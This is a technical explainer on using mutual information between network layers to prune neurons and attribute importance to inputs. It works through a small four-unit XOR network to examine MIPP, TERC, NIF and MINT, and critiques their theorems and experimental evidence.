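# Mutual information between layers as a way to find the neurons and inputs a network relies on

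## Mutual information, network layers and attribution

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The concept comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse noisy communication channels. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers began using it to choose which measurements to feed into a neural network. More recently, researchers have used it to decide which neurons they can delete from a network without harm. *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) presents a method for this called MIPP, which works from the output back to the input and keeps a neuron only if the next layer would lose information without it. At the input, the same test selects pixels.

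A list of the neurons and pixels that survive may explain what the network relies on, depending on what mutual information measures and what "relies on" means.

### Units, activations and random inputs

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies a simple nonlinear function a, which gives the next list, a(Wx + b). Each entry in that list is the output of one neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, one filter and all the values it produces correspond to a neuron. The word *unit* covers both, and a unit's *activation* is its value for a particular input.

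Once an ordinary network is trained, its weights are fixed and a given image always produces the same activations, so any randomness has to come from the inputs. Westphal and colleagues draw inputs at random from the space of possible inputs. Because every activation is a function of the input, every activation becomes a random variable too. The information in a neuron therefore depends on the population of inputs as well as the network.

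Pruning means removing parts of a network, usually with some retraining afterwards. Removing single weights leaves a matrix of the same shape with some entries set to zero, while removing whole units (structured pruning) leaves a smaller, dense matrix. Fan, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information* that computers can run small dense matrices without irregular memory access, which gives a greater speedup. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros for each layer, can record which units to keep. A zero in the mask holds that unit's activation at zero on every input, and a constant activation carries no information.

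### A network with four hidden units

A very small network is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. Its inputs A, B and C are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The hidden layer has four units:

- h1 = A
- h2 = A, a copy of h1
- h3 = B
- h4 = C

The next layer, u, has two units, u1 = h1 + h3 and u2 = relu(h1 + h3 − 1), where relu is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is u1 − 2u2. All the weights leaving h2 and h4 are zero, so neither unit affects u or the output.

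| A | B | u1 | u2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when A and B differ, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. C does not affect any row. Each row has probability 1/4, and the two middle rows produce the same u, so u is (0,0) with probability 1/4, (1,0) with probability 1/2 and (2,1) with probability 1/4.

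### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. For a variable X that takes values x with probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and with a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a constant has none. For the layer u the sum is ¼·2 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. One can read this as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what u is. Ask first whether u1 equals 1. Half the time the answer is yes and the game is over; otherwise one more question settles it.

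The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, is never negative, equals zero only when the two are independent, and cannot exceed the entropy of either one. Vergara and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, also stress that it registers any kind of dependence, linear or not, and that invertible, differentiable transformations of the variables leave it unchanged. This invariance is useful in a network, where doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights alters nothing downstream. That rescaling would change a score based on the size of those weights but not the unit's mutual information with the next layer.

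If h1 = 0, u is equally likely to be (0,0) or (1,0), and if h1 = 1, it is equally likely to be (1,0) or (2,1). One bit of uncertainty remains in either case, so H(u|h1) = 1 and I(h1;u) = H(u) − H(u|h1) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bit. The same calculation gives 0.5 bit for h3. It also gives 0.5 bit for h2, which has no connection to u but holds the same bit as h1. The table compares these values with the information that the same units carry about the final output.

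| Units read together | Bits about u | Bits about the output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 |
| h1, h2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h1, h3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| h2, h3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| all four | 1.5 | 1 |

The pairs in the table do not add up from their members. Conditional mutual information accounts for the discrepancy. It is the information that X and Y share for someone who already knows Z, averaged over the values of Z:

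I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y|Z=z).

Once h1 is known, its copy h2 adds nothing, so I(h2;u|h1) = 0. But h3 combined with h1 determines u completely, so h3 adds one bit, twice what it provides alone. Conditioning can therefore lower or raise mutual information. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, note that people commonly interpret a decrease as redundancy and an increase as synergy, meaning information that appears only when several variables are read together. They warn that both can occur at once, and if they cancel, conditioning on a variable Z changes nothing even though Z matters.

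### Adding units and passing through layers

The chain rule splits the information in a group into steps:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X).

For h1 and h3 it gives 1.5 = 0.5 + 1. Since conditional mutual information is never negative, adding a variable to a group cannot lower the group's mutual information with a target. Pruning a layer therefore either preserves or reduces its information about the next layer.

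Vergara and Estévez write the chain rule in a form that can be used to test a subset of variables. Let F be all the variables, S the ones to keep, ¬S the rest and C the target. Since I(F;C) = I(S;C) + I(¬S;C|S), discarding ¬S loses no information about C exactly when the last term is zero. In the four-unit network, keeping h1 and h3 meets this condition, as does keeping h2 and h3.

A second result, the data processing inequality, applies to a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so no operation on Y, random or deterministic, can create information about X that Y lacked. A plain layered network is such a chain. In the example, the three inputs together have 3 bits of entropy. The hidden layer preserves all 3, u retains 1.5 and the output retains 1. The course notes *Mutual Information* give the condition for equality, that Z must hold everything Y held about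 X. The step from u to the output fails this condition because (0,0) and (2,1) both lead to an output of 0.

The inequality implies that if pruning units destroys information about the input at one layer, retraining the layers above cannot restore it. However, a layer can also contain information that never reaches the output. For example, h4 carries C perfectly, but C does not reach the output.

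The example is simple because it uses bits. Activations in real networks are usually continuous, and mutual information can then be infinite. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the simplest case, a continuous variable paired with itself.

### From selecting features to selecting units

The next-layer test descends from feature selection, the task of finding a small set of measurements that still predicts a label. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, posed the problem as finding, among n features, the k that jointly have the most mutual information with the class. He preferred this to correlation, and XOR was one of his reasons: each input has zero correlation with the output, while the two inputs together carry the full bit. But he could not solve the problem exactly. One of the efficient estimators of the time needed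 samples "in the millions" for more than three or four features, and the number of subsets to compare was hopeless anyway. So he chose features one at a time, taking at each step the feature f with the highest value of

I(f;C) − β Σ I(f;s),

where s runs over the features already chosen. The second term penalises a feature that repeats what the set already contains, and Battiti found that a β between 0.5 and 1 suited many tasks. The shortcut gives up some of what made mutual information attractive. Taken singly, each XOR input has zero mutual information with the output too, so this score cannot tell the pair apart from noise.

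In 2005 Peng, Long and Ding replaced β with one over the number of features already chosen, which turns the penalty into an average. Vergara and Estévez show where both formulas come from. Ideally, one would maximise I(f;C|S), the information a candidate adds to the set S, which equals I(f;C) − I(f;S) + I(f;S|C). Both methods approximate the first two terms from pairs of variables and drop the third, which captures how features work together. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, had already brought almost two decades of such rules into a single framework and examined the statistical assumptions implicit in each.

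Forward selection, which Battiti used, starts with no features and adds them, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes them. Backward elimination usually takes more computation but often finds better subsets, because it evaluates each feature together with all the others that remain. In its basic form, neither method can undo an earlier addition or removal.

Feature selection can be applied to a network by treating a layer's units as the features and the next layer's activations as the label. Fan and colleagues name feature selection for older classifiers as their inspiration and prune from the top layer down. Westphal and colleagues cite both Battiti and Peng, and *MI-PRUN* (2026) uses mutual information to prune large language models. Unlike a label, which comes from the world and which the features may never fully determine, the next layer is computed from the units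 being tested, so the full set of units always determines it. In the example, I(h;u) therefore equals H(u).

### What an attribution is about

An attribution is any score or selection that indicates how much each input or unit matters to a network's behaviour. Battiti already thought his method gave developers a "useful diagnosis of the relevance of different features", but he ran it before training, so its results described the data. A selection made from a trained network's activations is more likely to reflect what matters to that network.

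An attribution to inputs identifies things that people can usually inspect, such as pixels, words or the columns of a table. With an attribution to units, someone still has to work out what the units represent. The two attributions can also differ in form. In the four-unit network, the input attribution is A and B, but the unit attribution based on information alone is h3 with either h1 or h2, because h1 and h2 both carry the bit A. Only the weights show which of the two the network uses.

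An attribution can also be global, covering a network's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, or it can concern a single input, as a heatmap does when it shows which pixels led a classifier to call one photograph a dog. MIPP's selections are global. Westphal and colleagues derive one set of masks from a dataset, and a different dataset would yield different masks. They point out that the edge pixels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are always black and contain no information. A test of this kind can drop those pixels for every image at once, but it cannot pick out the stroke that made one ambiguous digit a 7.

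Mutual information can depend strongly on the population. If B in the example were always 0, the weights would be the same, but u would take only two values, h1 would carry all of u's one bit of entropy, and h3 would carry nothing.

Mutual information can be split into scores for single inputs, but a neuron can score zero on an input where the network's output depends on it. I(h1;u) is a weighted average of scores, one for each pair of values of h1 and u. When A and B agree, observing h1 doubles the probability of the u that occurs, from 1/4 to 1/2, so the score is one bit. When they differ, u is (1,0), which has probability 1/2 whether or not h1 is observed, so the score is zero. Yet on the input A = 1, B = 0, switching h1 from 1 to 0 flips the network's output.

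## Keeping only the units that inform the next layer

MIPP prunes a network one pair of adjacent layers at a time. Write Xₗ for the activations of layer l, Xₗ₋₁ for those of the layer before it, and X′ₗ₋₁ for whichever of the earlier layer's units survive. Westphal and colleagues look for survivors that satisfy

I(X′ₗ₋₁; Xₗ) = I(Xₗ₋₁; Xₗ).

This is the next-layer criterion. In the four-unit network, h1 and h3 meet it together, and so do h2 and h3.

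Checking every subset could find such pairs in a small layer, but a layer of 64 units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. MIPP instead removes units one by one, using a test that comes from work on a different problem.

### Testing one variable at a time

The test is the transfer entropy redundancy criterion, or TERC. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, devised it for agents, programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions from a set of measurements. In the cart-pole task, for example, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and its measurements are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. A fifth measurement consisting of random noise would only get in the way. TERC detects it by comparing the uncertainty about the actions A with and without the variable Xᵢ:

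Φᵢ = H(A | all variables except Xᵢ) − H(A | all variables).

Φᵢ is the conditional mutual information between Xᵢ and A given the other variables, and TERC keeps Xᵢ if Φᵢ is greater than zero. TERC is named after transfer entropy, which usually measures how much the past of one time series helps predict another, but the formula for Φᵢ has no time lag. Westphal and colleagues added random variables to cart-pole and two other control tasks, and TERC excluded those variables.

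Westphal and colleagues prove that calculating Φᵢ for every variable against the full set, then deleting all the variables that score zero, loses information when variables repeat each other. In the four-unit network, with u as the target, h1 and h2 each score zero because the other has the same bit. Deleting both of them along with h4 leaves only h3, and the information about u falls from 1.5 bits to 0.5.

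TERC avoids this by deleting a variable as soon as it scores zero and testing the next one against those that remain. If the values are exact, one pass is enough, so a layer of n units needs n tests. The test keeps a unit if the others carry less information about the next layer without it. Later deletions only shrink the set of others, and a smaller set never has more information, so the unit remains necessary. No unit in the final set can be removed without losing information, although testing in a different order may produce a smaller set.

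In practice, Φᵢ is an estimate and is rarely exactly zero. For the reinforcement-learning tasks, Westphal and colleagues add a random variable after training, so the actions cannot depend on it. They keep only the variables whose scores differ from the random variable's score at the 95% level. MIPP uses a threshold instead. A journal version, *TERC* by Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

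### A run on the four-unit network

With u as the target and h1 first in line, the exact test proceeds as follows.

| Unit tested | Other units still present | Their bits about u | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | h2, h3, h4 | 1.5 | Remove h1 |
| h2 | h3, h4 | 0.5 | Keep h2 |
| h3 | h2, h4 | 0.5 | Keep h3 |
| h4 | h2, h3 | 1.5 | Remove h4 |

The survivors are h2 and h3. If h2 goes first instead, the same steps remove h2 and h4 and keep h1 and h3.

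Both selections satisfy the criterion, but the trained network gets the bit A only from h1. With h1 masked and no retraining, u1 equals B and u2 is always 0, so the output is B, which is wrong whenever A is 1. Raising both weights between h2 and u from 0 to 1 repairs the network completely. The order of testing therefore makes no difference here if the goal is a smaller network that will be retrained, but testing h1 first gives the wrong answer about which units the trained network was using.

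MIPP sorts the units by their individual information before it starts, but h1, h2 and h3 all have 0.5 bit, so sorting does not settle the matter. (The published description is also inconsistent about the direction: the text puts the least informative units first and the pseudocode the most informative.)

### Replacing information with a reconstruction loss

Calculating mutual information exactly is out of the question for real layers. Westphal and colleagues estimate it from prediction error, as the amount by which knowing X improves a prediction of Y:

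I(X;Y) ≈ (loss when predicting Y from nothing) − (loss when predicting Y from X).

If this estimate replaces both sides of the next-layer criterion, the loss from nothing cancels. What remains is a comparison between two losses: one for a predictor f that has all the units, and one for a predictor h that lacks unit i. The unit can go if

loss of h without unit i ≤ loss of f with all units.

The February 2025 version of MIPP does not have to train f, because the network already contains a function that computes the next layer from this one. For h it uses the same layer, retrained without the unit. The procedure for one pair of layers is then:

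1. Record the activations of both layers on 20 batches of inputs.
2. Rank the units by how well each one alone predicts the next layer, after five passes of training.
3. Mask one unit and retrain the layer, for up to 100 passes, to reproduce the next layer's original activations.
4. If the loss falls to the threshold, remove the unit for good and continue with the retrained layer. Otherwise put the unit back.
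5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining unit in the ranking.

When f is the network's own layer and the target is that layer's own output, the reference loss, a squared error, is exactly zero. A strict test then removes a unit only if the retrained layer also reaches zero error. An unused unit like h4 passes this test before any retraining. In principle, a unit with a constant activation also passes, because the bias can absorb its contribution. A duplicate unit is harder to remove because gradient descent shifts its weights to the surviving copy in small steps. An ordinary training run ends with a small positive loss, so the test would keep the duplicate.

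The threshold therefore largely determines which units are kept. Westphal and colleagues introduce it to study different degrees of sparsity, and they space its values evenly between the reference loss and the loss with no inputs. The share of units removed rises from almost none at the lower end of this range to almost all towards the upper end.

In the four-unit network, predicting u without any inputs gives a squared error of 0.6875, summed over u1 and u2. A layer that has only one of A and B can reduce this to 0.375. Any threshold above zero and below 0.375 gives the same selections as the exact test, provided that retraining finds the best weights. But if the threshold is 0.4 and h1 is tested first, h1 is removed without raising the loss, because h2 is a copy of it. Removing h2 then raises the loss to 0.375, which is still below the threshold. Only h3 is kept, because removing it would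 raise the loss to 0.6875. It has 0.5 bit of information about u but none about the final output, and no retraining can make the network compute the XOR of A and B from B alone.

A threshold on the error in one layer therefore sets no fixed limit on the error at the output. Unlike mutual information, the squared error also depends on the scale of the units. Doubling u1 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but quadruples u1's contribution to the squared error.

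### Working backwards from the output

MIPP starts with the last hidden layer and the output, then moves towards the input one pair at a time, like the method of Fan and colleagues and like ThiNet, a 2017 method that also prunes filters by looking at the next layer. At each step the target is the next layer after pruning, so the condition becomes

I(X′ₗ₋₁; X′ₗ) = I(Xₗ₋₁; X′ₗ).

The four-unit network shows the advantage of working backwards. If we work forwards, we first choose inputs that preserve the whole hidden layer, and we have to keep C because h4 equals C. We remove h4 in the next step, but by then we have already kept C. If we work backwards, we remove h4 first, so the inputs only have to preserve h3 and whichever of h1 and h2 we kept. A and B are enough for that.

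There is a practical benefit as well: a pruned target has fewer activations to predict.

Westphal and colleagues conclude that even the first layer retains only the information needed to reproduce the output, which is slightly too strong because MIPP can only keep or delete whole units. If a unit mixes information the output depends on with information it does not, the layer below has to preserve both. In the example, u1 alone determines the output, because its values 0, 1 and 2 always go with outputs 0, 1 and 0, so the exact criterion keeps u1 and removes u2. But u1 has 1.5 bits of entropy, half a bit more than the output, because it distinguishes 0 from 2 even though both give output 0.

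The last step treats the pixels as units. MIPP masks a pixel, retrains the first layer and checks whether the layer can still reproduce the activations of its surviving units. On MNIST, this mostly selects pixels near the centre of the image. The selection depends on the pruned network as well as the images, because the target is the activations of units that survived the earlier steps.

### What the criterion guarantees

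According to Westphal and colleagues' first theorem, the criterion holds exactly when some function can reconstruct the next layer from the surviving units. Their proof uses a variational formula for mutual information, but a shorter proof works for discrete activations. Let X be all the units in a layer, S the surviving units and Y the next layer.

1. The network computes Y from X, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = H(Y).
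2. Since I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S), the criterion holds exactly when H(Y|S) = 0.
3. H(Y|S) is the average entropy of Y over the possible values of S. None of these entropies is negative, so the average is zero exactly when each value s that can occur goes with only one value y.
4. Pairing each s with its y defines a function g such that Y = g(S). Conversely, if such a function exists, Y has no uncertainty left once S is known.

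If the units kept in the last hidden layer determine the output, and the units kept in the layer before it determine those units, then the earlier units also determine the output. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the input pixels. In the four-unit network, A and B determine h1 and h3, which determine u1, which determines the output.

The chain holds only if each layer gets its inputs solely from the layer before it. ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, also have skip connections that add earlier activations to later ones, and MIPP leaves these connections in place. The chain is also exact only if every step is exact. With a positive threshold, each layer may introduce some error, which the layers above can amplify. For continuous activations, both sides of the criterion can be infinite, in which case the equality does not guarantee that g exists.

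Westphal and colleagues also describe g as "discoverable by gradient descent" and infer from this that the pruned network can be retrained. They do not prove this. The function in the theorem can be any lookup table, but the pruned network can only approximate it with a layer of the form a(Wx + b).

In the example, u1 determines the correct output, but the output layer cannot compute it from u1. The required function maps 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 0, and no straight line passes through those three points, so a linear output layer cannot represent it. The layer's best fit is to output ½ every time, for a squared error of 0.25, which is no better than predicting without any input. Retraining the whole network could still fix this, because the lower layers could learn to compute XOR before the signal reaches u1. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent would find that solution.

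The practical test is safer than the theorem in this respect. When MIPP masks u2 and retrains the linear output layer, the loss rises from zero to 0.25, so any threshold below 0.25 keeps u2. If the test does allow a unit to be pruned, gradient descent has already found a replacement layer that works to within the threshold, and this is the evidence that the pruned network is trainable.

### Masks and datasets

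The second theorem concerns the relation between masks and whole datasets. Since MIPP's masks depend on the dataset, Westphal and colleagues treat the dataset as a random variable D and the mask as a random variable M. They build on a 2024 result by Kumar and colleagues, which relates how efficiently a pruned network learns from examples to the number of weights it has left plus I(D;M). A mask that depends on the data can, on this view, make up for some of the missing weights. Westphal and colleagues therefore want I(D;M) to be large, and their theorem is that a method preserves information between layers if and only if

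I(D;M) ≤ H(D).

But this inequality holds for any two variables, since mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either one. A method that returned the same mask for every dataset would satisfy it, with I(D;M) = 0, and so would a method that deleted units at random. The "only if" part is therefore trivially true, but the "if" part would mean that every pruning method preserves information between layers, which is false because keeping h3 alone does not.

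A high I(D;M) does not guarantee a good mask, because inverting every mask, so that it keeps what it deleted and deletes what it kept, leaves I(D;M) unchanged. Westphal and colleagues found in a synthetic experiment that accuracy rose with I(D;M), but they built those masks by hand from the positions of the informative inputs.

A second synthetic experiment supports the narrower claim that MIPP's masks respond to the data. It used a network with ten hidden units that converts a ten-digit binary number to decimal. Half the digits were equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the other half were almost always 1. Of the methods tested for pruning before training, only MIPP produced masks that depended on which digits varied. Westphal and colleagues explain that the network already performed perfectly, so the gradient of its loss gave the methods that rely on it no useful information.

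### Pruning results

The main experiments in the February 2025 version cover nine combinations of network and dataset: LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST; four ResNets and VGG11 on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes; and ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The VGG networks are stacks of layers without skip connections.

Westphal and colleagues pruned each network either after training or at initialisation, when its weights were still random. They compared MIPP with four methods in each setting.

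| When pruning takes place | Method | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
| After training | IMP | Size of the weights, over repeated rounds of pruning and retraining |
| After training | OTO | Repeated rounds, ten in these experiments |
| After training | ThiNet | Activations in the next layer |
| After training | SOSP-H | Approximate second derivatives of the loss |
| At initialisation | IterSNIP and IterGraSP | Gradients, over 100 rounds |
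| At initialisation | ProsPr | Gradients that take the coming training into account |
| At initialisation | SynFlow | Weights alone, without data |

After pruning a trained network, Westphal and colleagues trained it for another 60 epochs on MNIST or 120 on the CIFAR datasets. MIPP's threshold does not fix the number of deletions in advance, so they ran MIPP first and then set the other methods to remove the same overall proportion.

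MIPP did at least as well as the alternatives on most of the networks, whether they were pruned before or after training. The largest reported margins came at high sparsity, where MIPP beat the other methods by over 15% on ResNet18 and ResNet34 pruned at initialisation. The reported results for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 were similarly strong.

Part of this advantage comes from avoiding layer collapse, in which a method deletes an entire layer and leaves a network that cannot train. MIPP resisted collapse best in all nine combinations because of its threshold. Deleting the last informative unit in a layer would raise the loss to its value with no inputs, so the unit stays as long as the threshold is below that value. A method that ranks all the weights in a network on one scale has no such safeguard. Westphal and colleagues attribute MIPP's lead in average accuracy to the collapse of the other methods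 at high sparsity. An average that includes collapsed networks therefore overstates how much better MIPP chooses units when every method leaves a trainable network.

The comparison also puts some alternatives at a disadvantage. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow were designed to remove individual weights, and Westphal and colleagues adapted them to whole units by adding up each unit's weights. ThiNet cannot choose a different proportion of units to remove for each layer, so it had to remove the same proportion from every layer.

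MIPP chooses how much to prune from each layer, and in ResNets these proportions follow the network's block structure. Westphal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which shuffling the weights within each layer did little harm to networks pruned with SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, except at very high sparsity. Those methods worked because of how much they removed from each layer, rather than which weights they removed. Westphal and colleagues report no similar shuffle for MIPP, so its accuracy could also owe a good deal to its layer proportions. If so, that accuracy is weak evidence that the particular units it keeps are special. A test that kept MIPP's proportions but picked the units at random would help show how much the choice of units matters.

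Westphal and colleagues also randomly deformed the MNIST digits, adding variation unrelated to which digit each image showed. This made MIPP worse at pruning an untrained network but not a trained one. They attribute this to training, which filters out some of the irrelevant variation, whereas activations in an untrained network reflect everything in the image. The units MIPP selects from an untrained network therefore mainly reflect the data.

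### How the method changed

The October 2024 version differs enough that its results may not carry over. In that version, Westphal and colleagues predicted the next layer with separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. They trained these for 1,500 steps, then masked each unit in turn and trained for another 20 steps for VGG networks or 150 for the others. The reference loss was above zero because a fitted predictor makes errors, which avoided the problem of comparing everything with a perfect score. However, the extra steps could lower the loss even if the masked unit mattered.

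The separate predictors were also more flexible than a single layer. A network with two hidden layers can learn to map 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 0, so the earlier version could remove u2 in the example, which the later version keeps. The earlier version is closer to the mutual-information criterion, but a unit that passes its test does not come with a replacement layer that the pruned network can use.

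| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor of the next layer | Separate networks | The network's own layer |
| Control over sparsity | Confidence needed to keep a unit, from 50% to nearly 100% | Loss threshold |
| Theorem on masks and datasets | No | Yes |
| Largest dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| Alternatives after training | ThiNet, SOSP-H, GraSP, SynFlow | IMP, OTO, ThiNet, SOSP-H |

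The earlier version also had to reduce each convolutional filter's output to a single number before the test. Westphal and colleagues compared four ways to do this and chose the sum of the output's absolute values, which allowed high sparsity with little layer collapse. This sum discards where in the image the filter responded. A convolutional layer that serves as its own predictor can use the whole output.

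The earlier results were more mixed. GraSP and a baseline that reinitialised the weights both slightly outperformed MIPP on untrained VGG11 and, at high sparsity, on untrained VGG19. SOSP-H had better test accuracy than MIPP on trained ResNet34 when between 80% and 90% of the units were removed. MIPP was only competitive on untrained ResNet18 in the earlier version, whereas the later version reports a margin of over 15%.

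The test on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, appears only in the October version. MIPP removed an average of 71.1% from a trained ResNet50 and 55.6% from an untrained one. It generally had better test accuracy than ThiNet, the only alternative that fitted in memory. There is no ImageNet result for the procedure that uses the network's own layer.

Westphal and colleagues later submitted MIPP to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, which rejected it. They had written in the February 2025 abstract that MIPP outperforms "state-of-the-art methods", but changed this to "baselines" in the ICLR submission. In mid-2026, Westphal still listed MIPP as a preprint on his website.

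## Other scores built on information between units

MIPP tests a unit by checking what the remaining units can reconstruct. Most related methods instead score each link, unit or layer separately and rank them by score. This usually takes less computation, but it can give a high score to a unit that has no effect on the output, or lead to the deletion of every copy of information the output depends on.

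### Neural Information Flow

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, designed Neural Information Flow (NIF) mainly to explain a trained network, with pruning as a side benefit. NIF puts an information value on every link between adjacent layers. For input feature Xᵢ and a later unit Q, the formula is

NIF(Xᵢ, Q) = I(X;Q) − β Σ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ),

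where X is the whole input, j runs over the features numbered before i, and β is 0.0005. It resembles Battiti's rule of relevance minus redundancy, except that Battiti's first term concerns a single feature. Here the first term is the same for every feature, so features differ only through a tiny penalty that depends on how someone numbered them. In the four-unit network, A, B and C would all score one bit for h1, although h1 is just A. The experiments avoid this problem because they use a separate estimate for each pair of units.

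To attribute class c to feature i, NIF multiplies the link values along each path from the feature to the class and adds up the paths:

A(i,c) = Σ over paths ( Π over links NIF ).

Suppose the score of each link in the four-unit network is the mutual information between its two ends. The path from A through h1 and u1 then has links of 1, 0.5 and 1 bit, whose product is 0.5. The path through h1 and u2 gives 1 × 0.311 × 0.311, or about 0.097. The two paths through h2 have the same values, because h2 is a copy of h1 and the formula doesn't include weights.

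| Input | NIF total | Bits about the output, alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The totals correctly separate A and B from C, but A's total is twice B's, even though the network treats them identically. The excess comes entirely from h2, whose outgoing weights are all zero.

These totals are also not amounts of information. A's total is larger than the output's entropy of one bit, even though A alone provides no information about the output. A product of three values in bits is in cubic bits, so the comparison with entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, each link is multiplied by 0.693, and A's total falls to 0.40, below the output's entropy of 0.69. In a network with skip connections, where paths differ in length, changing the base could change which input ranks first.

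The data processing inequality limits the information that passes along a chain to that of the smallest link, not the product of the links. Links of 3 and 2 bits have a product of 6, but at most 2 bits can get through. The true amount may be much lower, as it is for A, because a step may lose the part of the signal that the previous step kept.

### How Davis and colleagues tested it

Davis and colleagues tried NIF on two small datasets with four features each: Iris, for telling three species of flower apart, and Banknote, for detecting forgeries. Their networks had over 96% accuracy on held-out data. In one Iris network, NIF singled out three of the five units in the last hidden layer, and the other two always had an activation of zero. This is a lenient test, since any reasonable method would find units that are always zero. Removing links with low NIF values reduced accuracy only a little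 at first, but accuracy eventually levelled off at about 33%, which is chance for three classes.

For MNIST, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare three attributions with the "raw" mutual information between inputs and classes. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when the samples do not overlap. A low p-value is evidence that the distributions differ.

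| Attribution | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.996 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.107 |
| NIF | 1.0 | 0.011 |

Davis and colleagues conclude that NIF did best and that its values probably come from the same distribution as the raw mutual information. But NIF is as far from the raw mutual information as the test statistic allows, and Integrated Gradients is the closest of the three methods. The p-values also match the standard approximation for samples of only four values each, whereas an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

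The test would be weak evidence even if NIF had scored best. It compares the distributions of scores but ignores which pixel has which score, so shuffling an attribution across the image would not change the result. Raw mutual information is also a poor standard for an explanation. In the four-unit network it is zero for A, B and C, so an attribution that matched it perfectly would miss both inputs that matter. It can also be high for an input the network ignores, if that input is correlated with one the network uses.

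### Weakest links and artificial inputs

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, rank a path by its weakest link instead of a product. They also score units in a way that catches XOR. For a quantity of interest M, such as the true label, the score of unit h is

F(h) = max over S of I(M; h | S),

where S is any set of other units in the same layer. With the output as M, h1, h2 and h3 each score one bit, because each of them determines the output once a suitable partner is known. Venkatesh and colleagues then multiply the score by the size of each outgoing weight. That reduces h2's links to zero.

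They checked the scores by deleting links. In 100 small networks trained on synthetic data, deleting links with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, although the scores explained only a modest part of the variation. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of six units, the relationship was very weak. The computation required also grows quickly with layer size, since each unit in a layer of n units has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets S.

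Another remedy for h2 is to change the inputs. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, 2020) defines effective information as the mutual information between a layer's input and output after a maximum-entropy perturbation, which replaces the layer's usual inputs with values that are as random as possible. If h1 to h4 become four independent coin flips, h2 is no longer a copy of h1, and its information about u drops from 0.5 bit to zero. However, h1 and h2 disagree in half of these artificial inputs, which never happens on real data.

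### Conditioning on the rest of the layer

Two pruning methods from 2020 score each link in the context of the other units. The first, *MINT* (Ganesh, Corso and Sekeh, 2020), estimates the information that filter j in one layer shares with filter i in the next, given every other filter in j's layer. It zeroes the weights of links that score below a threshold δ, then retrains the network once.

MINT does not use Shannon's mutual information. Its geometric version, before conditioning, is

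I(X;Y) = 1 − 2 ∬ p(x,y) p(x) p(y) / [ p(x,y) + p(x) p(y) ] dx dy.

This measure is zero for independent variables and never exceeds 1, so it stays finite for continuous activations. However, its values are not in bits, and the chain rule for Shannon information does not apply to them.

Conditioning on the whole layer can make duplicate units all look redundant, a problem TERC avoids by deleting one variable at a time. MINT calculates every score before it removes anything, so in the four-unit network any positive threshold would cut the links from both h1 and h2. A could then no longer affect the output, and retraining the remaining weights could not fix this.

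MINT can accidentally prevent this because it scores groups of consecutive filters together to save time on large networks. It keeps a group that contains both h1 and h2, because together they add a full bit about u. It can still remove both if they fall into different groups.

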